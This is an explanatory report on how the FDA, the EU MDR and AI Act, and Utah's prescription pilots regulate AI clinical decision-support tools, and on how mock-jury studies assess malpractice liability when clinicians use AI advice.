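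To make such a review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the information the software needs, how they built it and how well it did in testing. It also recommends putting the most important information first, so that the reader isn't overloaded. The FDA is concerned that clinicians will rely too much on the software, which it calls automation bias. This includes failing to act because the software didn't prompt them.

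### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review criterion, because the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to check its advice. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can go unregulated, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA makes the same distinction between advice on long-term back pain and advice on back pain after an injury.

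In these examples, urgency depends on the patient's condition, not the doctor's schedule. The FDA's description of exempt software assumes that the professional has enough time to understand the basis for the advice, but it doesn't specify how much time is enough. If the man has been breathless for months, his GP's decision probably isn't urgent in the FDA's sense. Yet a GP with a 10-minute appointment may have no more time to check the advice than an emergency doctor.

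The January 2026 revision mainly changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the 2022 version called for software to offer several options for the professional to choose from. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

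The FDA's choice not to enforce its rules protects developers less than a true exemption would. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law or explained how to decide whether only one recommendation is appropriate. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the FDA can start enforcing the rules again if it decides a product needs them.

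National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA's revised guidance also moved its discussion of urgent decisions from the criterion on professional judgement to the one on reviewing the advice. The FDA published the guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January to remove a leftover reference to the old arrangement. The move makes little practical difference, because software that fails either criterion is still a device.

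A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list, but it could encourage premature closure. The FDA's condition offers some protection, since software may show a single diagnosis only when the alternatives are highly improbable. For the breathless man, a tool that rated heart failure, lung disease and anaemia as plausible would have to show all three.

### A tool that lists diagnoses during a visit

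The FDA's examples include a tool, much like the one this GP might use, that takes a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results and gives a professional a differential diagnosis to review. A tool that also read the surgeon's and neurologist's letters would probably still qualify, because letters are ordinary medical information.

Small additions could turn the same tool into a device. It would become one if it analysed the man's heart tracing, showed a pop-up warning of a possible stroke, or gave its list to the man himself, as AMIE did with patients in Boston. Much of AI Consult's value in Kenya was supposed to come from its red alerts, and a US version that warned of life-threatening illness would probably need regulation.

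Lists of possible diagnoses are harder to classify when they include emergencies. A good list for a breathless patient may include a heart attack, and the FDA treats software that identifies possible heart attacks as a device. It doesn't explain how it would classify a list that includes one urgent diagnosis among several that can wait. A developer who left emergencies off the list to avoid regulation would make the tool more dangerous.

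It is also unclear whether an LLM can meet the review criterion. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a tool trained on 100,000 cases that suggests what to do after a mammogram. It is a device even though the doctor has enough time, because it doesn't show which facts most influenced its suggestions. An LLM can write a reason for suggesting amyloidosis and link it to the surgeon's letter. But it generates that reason in the same way as the suggestion, so the reason may not show what influenced the suggestion.

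The test also depends on what the developer intends the software to do, so it offers little protection when a GP pastes notes into a general chatbot whose developer doesn't sell it for diagnosis.

### EU rules and Prof. Valmed

The EU has no similar exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the company can sell it.

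Prof. Valmed, the tool in the ALLIANCE trial, is a class IIb medical device. It uses an LLM to search a database of approved medical sources and answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. VDE (2025), a German technology association that worked with the company on the approval, describes it as the first AI tool for clinical decision support to receive this certification.

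The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that a notified body has to assess, so Prof. Valmed counts as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much. These rules may improve what a GP sees on the screen, but the GP will have no more time to read it.

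These duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which is now in force, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems such as those used in hiring.

The European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, but Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament rejected the proposal in May 2026. The Commission can still limit duties that duplicate existing device rules, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

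The device classes may also change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed new wording for the rule that classifies software. COCIR, an industry group, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms such as "inform" and "drive" are too vague. For example, the same list of diagnoses might only inform a GP who has half an hour to consider it, but effectively drive the decision of one who has five minutes.

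Certification shows that a notified body has assessed the product and that the company has continuing legal duties. iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark* says these duties cover safety, performance, labelling and monitoring after the product goes on sale. The rules set no minimum score for diagnostic accuracy, and certification doesn't show that a tool is better than an uncertified one. In ALLIANCE, which used three cases, Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first only a third of the time.

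T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* promotes Prof. Valmed's recommendations as verifiable because they come with sources. The sources let a doctor check a recommendation, but they do not guarantee that it is correct or that the doctor will have time to check it.

### Who is liable for a mistake

A clinician is normally liable for malpractice only if their care fell below the accepted standard and harmed the patient. It isn't yet clear how AI advice affects that standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, the legal researcher Stremitzer says that doctors may increase their liability by accepting unusual AI advice, but that following AI could become the standard.

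Few court decisions address liability. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out AI companies' responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

Stremitzer and colleagues asked US adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice on the dose of a cancer drug. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it, according to Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021).

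A larger study examined doctors who miss something the AI has found. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The table gives the brain bleed results, taken from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

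| What the AI did | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist was significantly worse off when the AI disagreed, but its agreement didn't significantly help. This could be a particular problem for a GP whose LLM lists ten diagnoses, because a longer list is more likely to include whatever the GP missed, and the software may keep a record of the list. A GP who worries about this might test for every suggestion, which would lead to more false alarms.

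Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, according to 2 Minute Medicine. A jury that might blame the GP for ignoring a warning of a rare disease might be more forgiving if it knew that only 1 in 51 such warnings was correct, as in the invented example above. Clinics therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to find out a tool's false alarm rate among their own patients.

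Whether a radiologist looks at a scan before the AI's alert also affects how jurors judge a mistake. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study involving another brain bleed that the AI found and the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked only after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it. The study had nearly 300 jurors in two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

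A GP could get similar protection by noting their own diagnosis before opening the AI's list. But the approach that looks best to a jury may not be best for the patient. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better final decisions when they saw the AI's analysis first.

These experiments can't predict the result of a real trial, where jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together. A missed bleed on a scan is also easier to recognise as a mistake than a decision not to investigate the fourth diagnosis on a list. None of the experiments tested whether jurors would excuse a doctor who had only a few minutes to check.

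### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah is testing a system in which a doctor's review happens outside the appointment or, in some cases, not at all. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-issued acne prescriptions to adults there. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, the AI uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose from a list of approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't treat severe acne. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which covers renewals of existing prescriptions, also reduces oversight in stages. After the first two stages, described in Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous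 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, random checks cover about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews each prescription afterwards | Second stage, covering 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
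| Review of a sample only | Weekly | About 10% of prescriptions |

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician found no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Another 500 patients without a serious error would lower that limit to about 0.5%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's earlier recommendations, but that figure doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were or whether the patients' skin improved.

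In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Nolla, by contrast, worked with the board before launching.

Utah has made Nolla's liability clearer than that of most AI developers. Under the state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI, and injured users can still seek legal remedies. The agreement lasts 12 months and isn't a state endorsement.

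Federal law may still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Under the FDA's criteria, it appears to be a device, because it analyses photographs for a medical purpose and acts on the result without a professional's decision.

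Staged oversight suits acne better than breathlessness because acne is visible, its treatments are relatively low-risk, and a patient who doesn't improve can report it within weeks. If an AI missed the breathless man's amyloidosis, a physician who reviewed the case the next day would have the same incomplete text and might miss it too, and the error could go undiscovered for years.

Reviewing the advice after the visit could still help his GP. A colleague with 15 minutes that evening could read the AI's list, check the surgeon's letter and phone the man about his numb feet. This would be too slow for an emergency, and the practice would have to pay for the colleague's time.
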